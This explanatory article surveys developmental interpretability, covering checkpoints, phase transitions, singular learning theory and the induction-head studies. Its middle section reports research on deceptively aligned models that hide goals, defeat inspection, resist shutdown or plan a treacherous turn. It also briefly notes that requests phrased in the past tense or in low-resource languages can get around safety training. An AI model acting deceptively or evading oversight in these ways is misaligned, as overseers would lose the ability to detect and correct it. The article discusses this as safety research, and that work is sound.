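# Developmental interpretability: the case for and against studying how neural networks form their abilities during training

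## What developmental interpretability studies

Developmental interpretability studies a neural network's internal structure by following how that structure forms during training. It is a branch of interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside an AI model between input and output. Most interpretability researchers examine the parts of a finished model. Developmental researchers follow the model from its random start to its final state, because they think a part is easier to understand once they know when it appeared and what came before it. Many proponents also hope to make AI safer by noticing dangerous tendencies while developers can still change the training.

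### Training, checkpoints and the parts of a model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. They start out random, so its output does too. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. In each training step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. The sequence of states the model passes through is its training trajectory. A checkpoint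 is a copy of the weights saved at one moment on that trajectory, and anyone who has it can run it like a finished model.

Modern language models are trained in several stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document these stages in *Olmo 3* for a model with 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the team trained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine more days and consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its own attempts succeed.

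Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them, so the final state is a sum of contributions that a researcher can separate. Some of these contributions come from attention heads, which calculate how relevant the other available positions are to each position and bring in information from them in proportion. Other components then transform the information at each position separately. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the circuit raises the predicted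 probability of "B".

A capability is something a model's weights enable it to do, and behaviour is what it outputs on a given input. A model may have capabilities that its behaviour doesn't show. One that learned to refuse certain requests in post-training may still be able to fulfil them, and a clumsy prompt may fail to bring out an ability that a better one would. As Barez and colleagues point out, this means behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

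Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation behind a model's behaviour. Researchers look for circuits and then intervene on them. In ablation, they switch off a component and see what stops working. In activation patching, they copy a component's activity from one run into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives the example of recording one component's activity while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then inserting it while the model processes one about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component plays a causal part in recalling the city.

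Kendiukhov compares this work on finished models to anatomy, and developmental interpretability to embryology. Developmental researchers use largely the same tools, but apply them at many checkpoints to learn when a circuit formed, what it replaced and whether it will last. Comparing checkpoints is difficult because a model can change how it represents concepts internally as it learns. A detector that picks out a concept at one checkpoint may work badly at the next, so researchers have to establish that both checkpoints contain the same feature before describing how it changed.

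### An example: neurons that respond to one class

Networks that sort photographs into classes contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class and weakly to the rest. For years these neurons looked like a key to the whole network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe the appeal: a neuron with a nameable preference seems to tell us what the network is "doing". They measured the preference with an index,

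(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and *b* its average activity for all the others. A neuron that treats all classes alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos then built the index into the loss, so that training itself pushed selectivity down or up. Pushing it down raised the test accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by over 2%. In another, ResNet20, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and accuracy changed by only 2%. Pushing it up made every network worse.

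*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why training produces such neurons. The researchers trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell back within a few more in the early and middle layers. The researchers then varied the timing of the penalty on selectivity in those layers. Applying it from the very beginning made the network clearly less accurate, but starting it after one epoch or five made almost no difference. When they lifted the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took 20 epochs or more to recover.

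Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network are remnants of a short period when they were useful. They suspect that very early in training, the network's layers act almost like one linear operation, so crude class predictions can pass straight from early layers to late ones.

In the last group of layers, selective neurons persist and still matter, as one would expect just before the network outputs a class. Earlier researchers had already found that the selective neurons in other layers were dispensable by switching off neurons in trained networks. Studying training added an explanation for why those neurons exist, which the team tested by changing selectivity at chosen points in training. The result covers one architecture and one set of images, and the mechanism by which early selectivity helps remains unknown. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman,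 Khan and colleagues (2026) present the work as a warning to interpretability researchers and say that selective neurons turned out to damage performance. That is a little strong, because reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in ResNet20 did not change accuracy.

### A broad idea and a narrow programme

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) proposes a general rule for cases like this one, which is that researchers should run any analysis of a trained model on several earlier checkpoints too. In the title, Saphra mocks explanations that consider only a model's final state by likening them to explanations of animal traits that ignored evolution. Drawing on biology, Saphra suggests that a structure inside a model may be vestigial, may have depended on an earlier structure, may have won out over a competitor, or may be a side effect of training.

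In Saphra's own example, colleagues had fine-tuned many copies of a text classifier with different random seeds and found that the copies fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. The final models alone weren't enough to rule out the possibility that one cluster consisted of slower runs on their way to the other. Intermediate checkpoints ruled this out by showing that models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did cross over to the better one. Saphra grants that causal claims require interventions as well as observation, and that some simple claims about a finished model can be made without studying its training.

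The essay estimates that all this adds very little cost, but that is true only if somebody has saved the checkpoints. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took 1,024 specialised processors about 56 days and cost $2.75 million, by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate. Few university groups could repeat that to study the intermediate stages, so the field relies on a few public suites of models. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a family of language models with checkpoints from throughout training on a public body of text, the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released hundreds of checkpoints with its first *OLMo* (2024) models, along with training code and logs. For a later OLMo generation, AI2 provides a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, and for Olmo 3 it released the whole sequence of stages, including post-training. Most other downloadable models are available only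 in their final form.

Researchers can also use checkpoints for experiments. They can start several training runs from the same checkpoint, vary one factor, such as the order of the data, and compare what the models learn. But if a change begins and ends between two checkpoints, they show only the model before and after it.

The name "developmental interpretability" comes from a more specific programme that Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023). They define the subject as the study of how structure emerges step by step through phase transitions, which are rapid qualitative changes during training. To explain these transitions, they use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning for models in which many different weight settings give the same function. They hope to understand a network one transition at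 a time and combine the pieces into an account of the finished model. Their working hypothesis is that enough of what a network learns arises in transitions for them to serve as an organising principle. They acknowledge that this could fail if transitions turn out to be too rare, or too frequent to sort through. Transitions might also involve most of the network at once, or produce structures that do not add up to a picture of the whole.

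In a comment under the post, Hoogland wrote that the 2023 programme differs from Saphra's approach in this emphasis on phase transitions as the theory describes them. The two overlap a good deal in everyday work, since both begin by comparing checkpoints. But the broad idea does not need the theory. If most structure turned out to form gradually, the programme would lose its organising principle, but Saphra's advice would be just as good.

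Barez and colleagues also distinguish work by its purpose. They reserve "developmental interpretability" for work that aims to explain how mechanisms form, and use "interpretability across time" for work that aims to forecast and control what a model will become. An explanation succeeds if the signs of a transition match the formation of a real mechanism, a forecast if it comes true, and an intervention if it changes the outcome. Biderman and colleagues, who argue for work on forecasting and control, list its goals in order of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of the model before the run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training so that it reliably produces the desired properties. The distinction is blurry in practice, because Hoogland and colleagues had already written about aborting training when a dangerous transition is detected, which is a form of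 control.

### Three things called a phase transition

In physics a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of matter, as when water freezes. Writers on neural networks use the phrase for at least three different events.

The most visible pattern is an S-shaped performance curve, in which a model's score on a task stays flat for a long time, climbs steeply and then levels off. The curve describes the model's behaviour, but its shape sometimes depends partly on how the test is scored. If a test gives credit only for answers that are right in every detail, the score can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps but not all, because others also appear in smooth measures.

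People also use the phrase for a reorganisation of the network's internals, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles within a short stretch of training. Researchers have to examine the internals to establish that this has happened. The reorganisation need not coincide with a sudden improvement in performance. A circuit can grow slowly and affect the answers only once it outweighs an older mechanism, and many heads that each change gradually can together produce a steep performance curve.

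The remaining sense of "phase transition" concerns the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the weights is a location and its loss is the height. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, a training run lingers on a plateau near one kind of solution, then drops quickly to another. A Bayesian transition is a shift in a probability distribution over all weight settings, and involves no training run. Each setting's probability depends on how well it fits the examples seen so far. As examples accumulate, most of the probability can jump, at certain sample sizes, from a region of simple, less accurate solutions to one of more complex, more accurate solutions. Singular learning theory defines and predicts the Bayesian kind.

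Whether Bayesian and dynamical transitions go together is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues studied a network so small that its weights can be drawn on paper as regular polygons. The polygons involved in the Bayesian transitions also appeared at the plateaus of real training runs. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar conjecture about most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions, because the same landscape shapes both kinds. They acknowledge that the two kinds are distinct in principle, and that a single training run resembles a single particle, for which physics has no notion of a phase transition. A steep curve on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a new circuit and even weaker evidence for a transition of the kind the theory describes, so researchers need to measure each separately.

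## How watching training is meant to make AI safer

The safety case for developmental interpretability depends on a theory of change, a chain of steps that should lead from the research to a practical benefit. Hoogland and colleagues gave the best-known version in 2023. Researchers would detect that a network's structure is changing during training, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and work out how the new structure fits with those already there. Developers would then act on the findings. In the most modest version of the plan, they would use them to decide when and where to apply tests and interpretability tools built by others, so that safety checks take less work. The most ambitious version is to prevent a dangerous capability or a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend) from forming, or to abort the training run when they see it start to form. *Learning dynamics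 and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a 2025 outside review of AI safety research, describes much the same chain, with the added hope of predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge.

### What each step assumes

Detection works only if a change affects something researchers can measure, and does so early enough to be useful. In the discussion under the 2023 post, its co-author Daniel Murfet called training and test performance "lagging indicators" of phase transitions. In the small models he and his colleagues had studied, a measure from singular learning theory seemed to respond sooner. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could foresee a transition before it happened. Murfet did not know whether the measure would change early enough to catch a structure as it started to form, but guessed that the information needed to understand the structure would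 be available at the transition itself. A signal that appears partway through a change can still show auditors where to look, but it is much less useful for prevention.

Researchers can locate a change only if it is confined to a manageable part of the network, such as a few attention heads, which they can test by ablation. If the change is spread across most of the weights, they learn little beyond when it happened.

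Interpretation is probably the hardest step, because researchers have to tell harmful structures from harmless ones, and measuring how much a network has changed doesn't show which kind it has formed. Near the end of Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), one of the two characters grants that researchers can plot a curve over training and notice that something has changed, then asks, "but what then?" and gets no answer.

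The options for acting differ greatly in expense and in how much understanding they require. To audit a model, developers need to know only when and where to look. To change the data, they have to know which data are driving the change in the model. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a model that is starting to memorise sensitive text, where developers could adjust the data before the memorisation sets in. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards the training done since then, and the same structure may form again if nothing else is different. A week was about an eighth of Olmo 3's training time, so losing one would have cost roughly $340,000 if spending was even. Stopping altogether means abandoning the whole run, and although research can supply reasons to stop, somebody with the authority to do so must be willing. The interpretability company Goodfire focuses on acting during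 training, and in *Intentional design* it describes its aim as guiding training by understanding what the model is learning.

Some benefits don't require every step. Biderman and colleagues rank three goals by difficulty: prediction, intervention and design. Developers already predict the loss of large models from smaller ones and use the forecast to notice early when a run is off course. To intervene, they would also have to recognise a bad trajectory while there was still time to redirect it. To design training, they would have to know which behaviours are stable enough to aim for, since some vary from one random seed to the next.

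All three abilities are possible in principle without understanding. A team could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them. Biderman and colleagues would count that as a scientific failure, because they regard the abilities as signs of a theory, not substitutes for one. For safety, it would be less of a failure, since a developer can stop a run in response to a warning that nobody fully understands. But a fitted curve is reliable only for runs that resemble the ones it was fitted to, and a run that produces a new and dangerous ability may not resemble them.

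### Examining a model before it can hide

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had already given a different reason to examine models during training, the risk of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well to get through training with some other goal intact. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) sorts the aims of interpretability by difficulty. Explaining one component that a researcher has picked out is relatively easy. Establishing that no part of a model has some dangerous property is much harder, but safety requires it. It is harder still if the model is working against the people examining it.

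Hubinger expects such a model to have simple ways of defeating inspection. For example, it might plan to behave well until something very strange happens, which it could do without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. Hubinger compares this to lie detectors, which people could probably learn to beat by reasoning about how they work. If inspecting the finished model is likely to fail, the best chance may be to follow training closely enough to see the model plan its evasion before it succeeds.

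An interpretability tool may work only on models that are not deceptive, in which case researchers can't know whether to trust it. To avoid this problem, Hubinger proposes precursor checking, which means looking for something that deception requires while the model is not yet deceptive. One candidate is long-term planning. A model that cares only about the immediate future has little reason to behave well now for the sake of an opportunity much later, so developers could try to keep its planning horizon short. This works only if deception requires long-term planning. Hubinger notes that even a short horizon might not be enough, because a model could cooperate with later versions of itself and so act as if it planned further ahead.

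In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, published in September 2022, Hubinger asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment and to running experiments that might predict when it would arise. Some of the suggested experiments look for precursors by testing when a model trained to be helpful starts to avoid being shut down, or gives a worse answer now so that it can help more later. Hubinger doubted that developers could train deception out of a model, because training against the signs of deception might only teach the model to hide them. The benefit of finding deception would be the chance to study it and to switch to a different way of building AI, preferably one unlikely to fail for the same reasons, though switching would cost far more than rolling back a training run.

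But Hubinger also notes in the same post that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception at all, just as a factory-cleaning robot need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might have learned only that obeying an overseer is generally a good way to get what it wants. Researchers would then have no deceptive plan to catch as it formed, and would have to recognise a much vaguer disposition, which might look very similar in a sincerely obedient model. The argument for early inspection also assumes that there is a period when the precursors are visible and the model can't yet hide them. Hubinger's posts make this plausible, but include no measurements of how long the period would last in a large model.

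*Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023), a workshop paper, argues that static benchmarks are not enough and calls for researchers to monitor models at several stages, including data selection and training. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *38.2*, Hoogland hoped "someday" to detect that a model was planning a treacherous turn, in which it cooperates until it is in a position to stop.

### Sudden changes and four ways to fail

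In another comment under Hoogland and colleagues' post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that they had undersold their case. While a model changes slowly, he reasoned, people watching from outside can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond, but at a phase transition extrapolation fails. Transitions therefore matter most for safety, however much or little of the network's knowledge they account for. Wentworth's argument needs only the dangerous surprises to happen at transitions. This is a weaker assumption than Hoogland and colleagues', which is that enough structure forms in transitions for a history of them to explain the model.

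Wentworth's argument depends on somebody measuring the right thing during the slow periods. It also depends on whether the internal structure changes suddenly or only the behaviour does. If behaviour jumps because a slowly growing circuit has begun to dominate, a researcher who could measure the circuit would have had time to extrapolate from its growth. If the structure itself appears all at once, internal monitoring may give no more warning than an ordinary test, although it could still help to explain what happened. A programme that looks only for sudden structural changes could therefore miss the slow ones that offer the best chance of an early warning.

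Hoogland and colleagues called the four ways in which their agenda could fail the "Axes of Failure".

| Transitions are | What researchers would find | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too infrequent | A few large structures, such as induction heads, form suddenly, but almost everything else is acquired gradually | Studying transitions misses most of what the network learns |
| Too frequent | Some part of the weights is almost always in transition | Researchers can't tell which changes deserve attention |
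| Too large | Many transitions involve most of the network and can't be broken down | Researchers have to reinterpret the whole model each time |
| Too isolated | Important structures form in transitions but don't fit together | The separate explanations never add up to an account of the finished model |

How serious each failure would be depends on the goal. Isolated transitions would prevent researchers from explaining a whole model through its history, but would matter little to a developer who wanted a warning about one dangerous ability. On Wentworth's view, infrequent transitions are a smaller problem, provided the dangerous changes are among the sudden ones. Transitions that are too frequent would make both goals harder to reach. The authors set no thresholds, so how many transitions are too many is a matter of judgement.

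They responded most explicitly to the worry that transitions are too large. Earlier researchers had found that networks can perform very well even when training can move the weights only within a space of very few dimensions, and that a network sorting inputs into *k* categories tends to learn within a slowly changing *k*-dimensional space. These findings are encouraging, but they do not show that a change will be confined to a few components, because a single direction in this space can involve a small adjustment to every weight in the network. Pruning provides more direct evidence that some functions depend on a limited part of the network, since engineers can delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

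All four conditions concern the first three links of the chain. Even if transitions were rare enough to follow, small enough to locate and easy to fit together, developers might still have no useful way to act on them.

### From data to generalisation

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed Hoogland and colleagues' post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but questioned its emphasis on phase transitions. Kosoy thought the agenda should probably centre on generalisation, or how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Developers need their alignment methods to keep working in new circumstances, and singular learning theory might explain when they will, "phase transitions or no". Kosoy also suggested that a sufficiently general theory might help to infer what people value from what they do, if human learning generalises in a similar way. If generalisation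 is the right emphasis, the agenda could remain viable even if most structure forms gradually. It would then depend more on the link between the theory and real training, which Kosoy considered a missing piece.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) treat post-training, the main way developers align models today, as a way of changing the data that a model learns from. The data shape the loss landscape, which guides training. Training produces an internal structure, which determines what the model does with unfamiliar inputs. Developers change the data and then check the model's behavior on whatever inputs they think to test, without examining the steps in between.

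Training data do not determine a single model. Many settings of the weights give an equally low loss, and some of them solve the task in essentially different ways. Two models can therefore give the same answers to every training example and test question and still behave differently after release. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' internal algorithms, so they want researchers to study those algorithms as well as the models' scores.

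They then argue that even perfect data might not be enough. Suppose the intended solution fits the data best but is complicated, while an unintended shortcut fits slightly worse and is simpler. Singular learning theory measures the complexity of each with a number called the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Let *C* be the extra complexity of the intended solution, and *G* the amount by which its average loss per example is lower. For an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the shortcut after *n* examples is approximately

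*C* log *n* − *G* *n*.

The shortcut's advantage in simplicity grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the penalty for its worse fit grows in proportion to *n*. The learner therefore favors the shortcut as long as *n* / log *n* is smaller than *C* / *G*, and the intended solution after that. With invented values of 10 for *C* and 0.001 for *G*, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. If the two solutions differ only in rare cases, so that *G* is 0.000001, it comes at about 190 million. This is a concern for alignment because the cases in which a shortcut goes badly wrong may be so rare that they barely affect the average loss.

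Research on the geometry of the loss directly examines how well this describes networks trained by gradient descent. The argument also assumes that the aligned solution is the more complicated one, which the formula cannot establish. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this likely because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, whereas a rough rule that satisfies most training examples can be simple. They also worry about undesirable patterns that are deeply embedded in real data. For example, a very capable AI might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and sideline them while appearing to respect their authority. But simplicity can also favour the behaviour developers want. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite in support of their argument, small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a simpler solution that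 generalised, then left it for a more complex one that relied on memorised cases.

This is a good argument for studying how data shape models, but it is less specific to training history than Hubinger's. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland said researchers can track how the local shape of the loss landscape changes over training, or take a single snapshot and ask how that shape changes when they evaluate the model on different data. The second approach requires no checkpoints. In February 2025, Timaeus, the research organisation that Hoogland directs, likewise described its plans as both "reading" a model's structure and "writing" it by controlling the training data. Timaeus reported that it had verified basic predictions of the theory and applied its tools to models with billions of weights, but acknowledged that this did not yet establish whether the understanding would improve safety.

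Reinforcement learning complicates the path further, because a model's actions affect the data it is trained on next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues listed this as an open challenge and expected reinforcement learning to become a key part of training.

### Objections to the reasoning

People use the finished model, so researchers need a reason to study its training as well. Tests cover only some inputs and can't distinguish between models that behave the same on those inputs, but that is a reason to look inside the finished model. To justify the extra work of studying training, researchers need to show that some structures are easier to understand as they form, that a finished model could hide them, or that developers can deal with a problem with less effort if they find it early. The class-selective neurons are an example of the first benefit. The second is Hubinger's argument, which remains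 conjectural. The third depends on whether developers have interventions that work.

A more practical sceptic would accept the case for watching training but use behavioural tests to do it. If a company wants to know when its model becomes able to write malware, it can test for that ability at every checkpoint. Such tests are easy to run and interpret, and they need no theory of learning. Internal measures have to offer something that these tests do not. They might reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test for, or a mechanism that had formed before it affected behaviour. They might also help when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Timaeus was working with the UK's AI Security Institute on whether its methods could distinguish test scores due to memorisation from those due to a general ability.

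These measures can be practical to compute. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples of nearby weight settings were often enough for a consistent estimate of the local learning coefficient, even in large models, although sampling uses more memory than training. Behavioural tests are still the natural default, so it is fair to judge an internal measure by what it adds to them. If the measure changes at the same checkpoint as an ordinary test score, it adds little warning.

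Many people who work on safety would rather improve post-training than investigate pretraining, because companies are releasing models now and can't wait for a science of learning before they reduce harm. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary but say that the current ones are brittle. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and users can get around it by putting a forbidden request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They also describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's bias.

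These examples are good evidence that many existing fixes are shallow, but they don't show that changes made earlier in training would go deeper. Researchers have to test that by making such changes and then trying to undo them. Biderman and colleagues present their science as a supplement to existing safeguards, so they have little conflict with the pragmatists except over resources.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the pragmatists with the history of the steam engine. Engineers developed it by tinkering, but as they ran engines at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) drew the same parallel in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. But the history can also support the pragmatists, because useful engines came first and the accidents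 helped show what the theory needed to explain. The case against waiting to develop a theory of AI therefore depends largely on how likely it is that the first serious AI accident would be too large to learn from. Even if AI eventually needs such a theory, singular learning theory may not be the right one.

Others doubt that researchers can reach the level of understanding that safety requires, and would put the effort into policy and safeguards around deployed models instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this doubt is "quite plausible", but cite the interpretable features already found in large language models as evidence that some understanding is possible. The objection is stronger against the ambitious version of the plan than the modest one, because researchers might learn enough to direct an audit long before they could explain a whole model.

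The same knowledge might also help companies build more powerful AI. Samin asked Murfet about foreseeing transitions and whether this would advance capabilities, but Murfet's reply did not address capabilities. Hoogland (2025) wrote in *SLT for AI Safety* that developers use essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the choice of data. If so, a theory of how to choose data will also help anyone who wants a more capable model. Biderman and colleagues list saving a failed training run among the benefits of better prediction.

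The risk depends on how the research is used. An alarm for signs of deception would do little to make a model more capable, but a reliable way to build chosen abilities into a model could do a lot, so the concern grows as researchers move from predicting what models will learn towards designing it. One defence of the research is that companies have made enormous progress with almost no theory of how structure relates to generalisation, and may therefore gain less from such a theory than safety researchers would. That defence is reasonable while the theory offers companies little they can't get by trial and error, but it weakens as the research succeeds.

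## Induction heads: an abrupt change traced to a mechanism

The standard example of this research concerns the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied checkpoints from throughout the training of 34 transformers. They linked an abrupt improvement in the models' behaviour to the formation of particular attention heads, then changed the architecture to test whether the link was causal.

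### How two heads predict the next token

In the sequence A B C A B ?, where each letter stands for a token, C is a good guess for what comes next because it followed B the first time. To make that guess, the model has to find the earlier B and read off the token after it.

An attention head calculates how relevant each available position is to the current one by comparing the current position's query with the available position's key. Queries and keys are both lists of numbers. In the induction circuit, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity to the current position.

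| Position | Token | Information the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None, since nothing comes before |
| 2 | B | A came before |
| 3 | C | B came before |
| 4 | A | C came before |
| 5 | B | A came before |

The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. At position 5, its query depends on the current token, B. Its keys depend on the information that the previous-token head added, so the query matches the key at position 3, where the preceding token is B. The induction head attends to position 3 and copies the token there, C, which raises the predicted probability of C.

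An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the two positions the circuit has to connect share no information at the start. Position 3 holds only C and position 5 holds only B until a head in an earlier layer adds information the circuit can use to match them.

The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must make the model more likely to predict that token. Different circuits can meet this definition. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they saw signs of a circuit in which the first head passes on the position of the earlier B and the second attends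 to the next position.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this account in two-layer models and published the results alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule that matched on one preceding token preserved about 65%. Matching on two preceding tokens as well raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

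### A score for learning from context

Olsson and colleagues suspected that this circuit produced most in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th.

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The score is 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. A loss of 3.0 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.6 means about 7.4%, so the extra context raises that probability by a factor of about 1.5. A more negative score means more in-context learning, although researchers often drop the minus sign and speak of 0.4 nats.

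The subtraction removes much of the effect of the model's general competence from the score. A better model with losses of 2.5 and 2.1 would get the same score. The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was fairly arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, also called few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues preferred the difference in loss because it did not depend on which tasks they chose, but they acknowledged that it could not isolate any particular skill.

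### Three changes in one window

Early in training, the models gained less than 0.15 nats from the additional context. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gain rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than before or after. For the large models, the window came 1–2% of the way through training. In a series of small models, the change came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of these changes.

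So behaviour and internal structure changed together, and individual predictions changed as one would expect from the mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The evidence for the coincidence is stronger in the small models, because the team saved 200 checkpoints of each. The larger models had only 14 or 15 each, saved at increasing intervals, so very few fell near the window. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also finished its planned initial rise at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the small models' window. This cannot fully explain the bump, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no bump.

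Olsson and colleagues themselves raised a more serious alternative, that the abrupt change may happen when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads and many other useful circuits would then form at the same time, and the other circuits might account for much of the improvement.

### Changing when the circuit can form

To go beyond coincidence, the team built models with a "smeared key". In these models, the key at position *j* is a mixture of the ordinary keys for that position and the one before:

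*k*′(*j*) = *s* · *k*(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · *k*(*j* − 1),

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. If *s* is 1, the head is an ordinary one. If it is lower, the key at position 3 in the example carries information about B as well as C. A single head can then match it to the B at position 5 without help from an earlier layer.

If induction heads produce the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper ones might show it sooner. With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and two-layer models went through the transition earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way.

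The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. But removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed. Other parts of the network may have come to rely on the head later. As Barez and colleagues point out, the smeared key instead intervenes on the formation of the circuit. When the researchers changed whether and when the circuit could form, the ability changed too.

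The one-layer result also weakens the alternative explanation. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, so a general ability to do so can't have improved its score.

The experiment did not isolate the induction circuit, because smeared keys let every head use information about the previous token for any purpose. The published results cover only one- and two-layer models, with one training run of each. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and warned against inferring much about large models.

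For large models, the evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was mainly correlations and striking examples. One induction head in a model with 13 billion weights also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped to sort made-up phrases such as "blue pear" and "March snake" into four categories, and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These examples show that some induction heads do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning they account for.

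### Abrupt change from parts that learn smoothly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, analysed the transition in a two-layer model that they could retrain many times. Each training sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The researchers drew new labels at random for each sequence, so the model had to copy the answer from the context. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, while the model split its predictions between the two labels in the sequence, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

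All eight heads in the second layer acquired some induction behaviour, and their contributions added up. Accuracy was still around 98% after removing the strongest head, or after removing all the others and keeping only the strongest. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so a researcher who only removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that most of them did nothing. The extra heads also helped during training, because models with only one head in the second layer learned the task more slowly.

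To find out why the change was abrupt, the researchers held some of the model's internal activity at its correct values from the start of training and let the rest learn, a method they called clamping. This separated the circuit into three parts, one that carries the previous token forward, one that matches the query to the right key, and one that copies the answer to the output. Matching and copying each improved smoothly when the researchers supplied the other parts.

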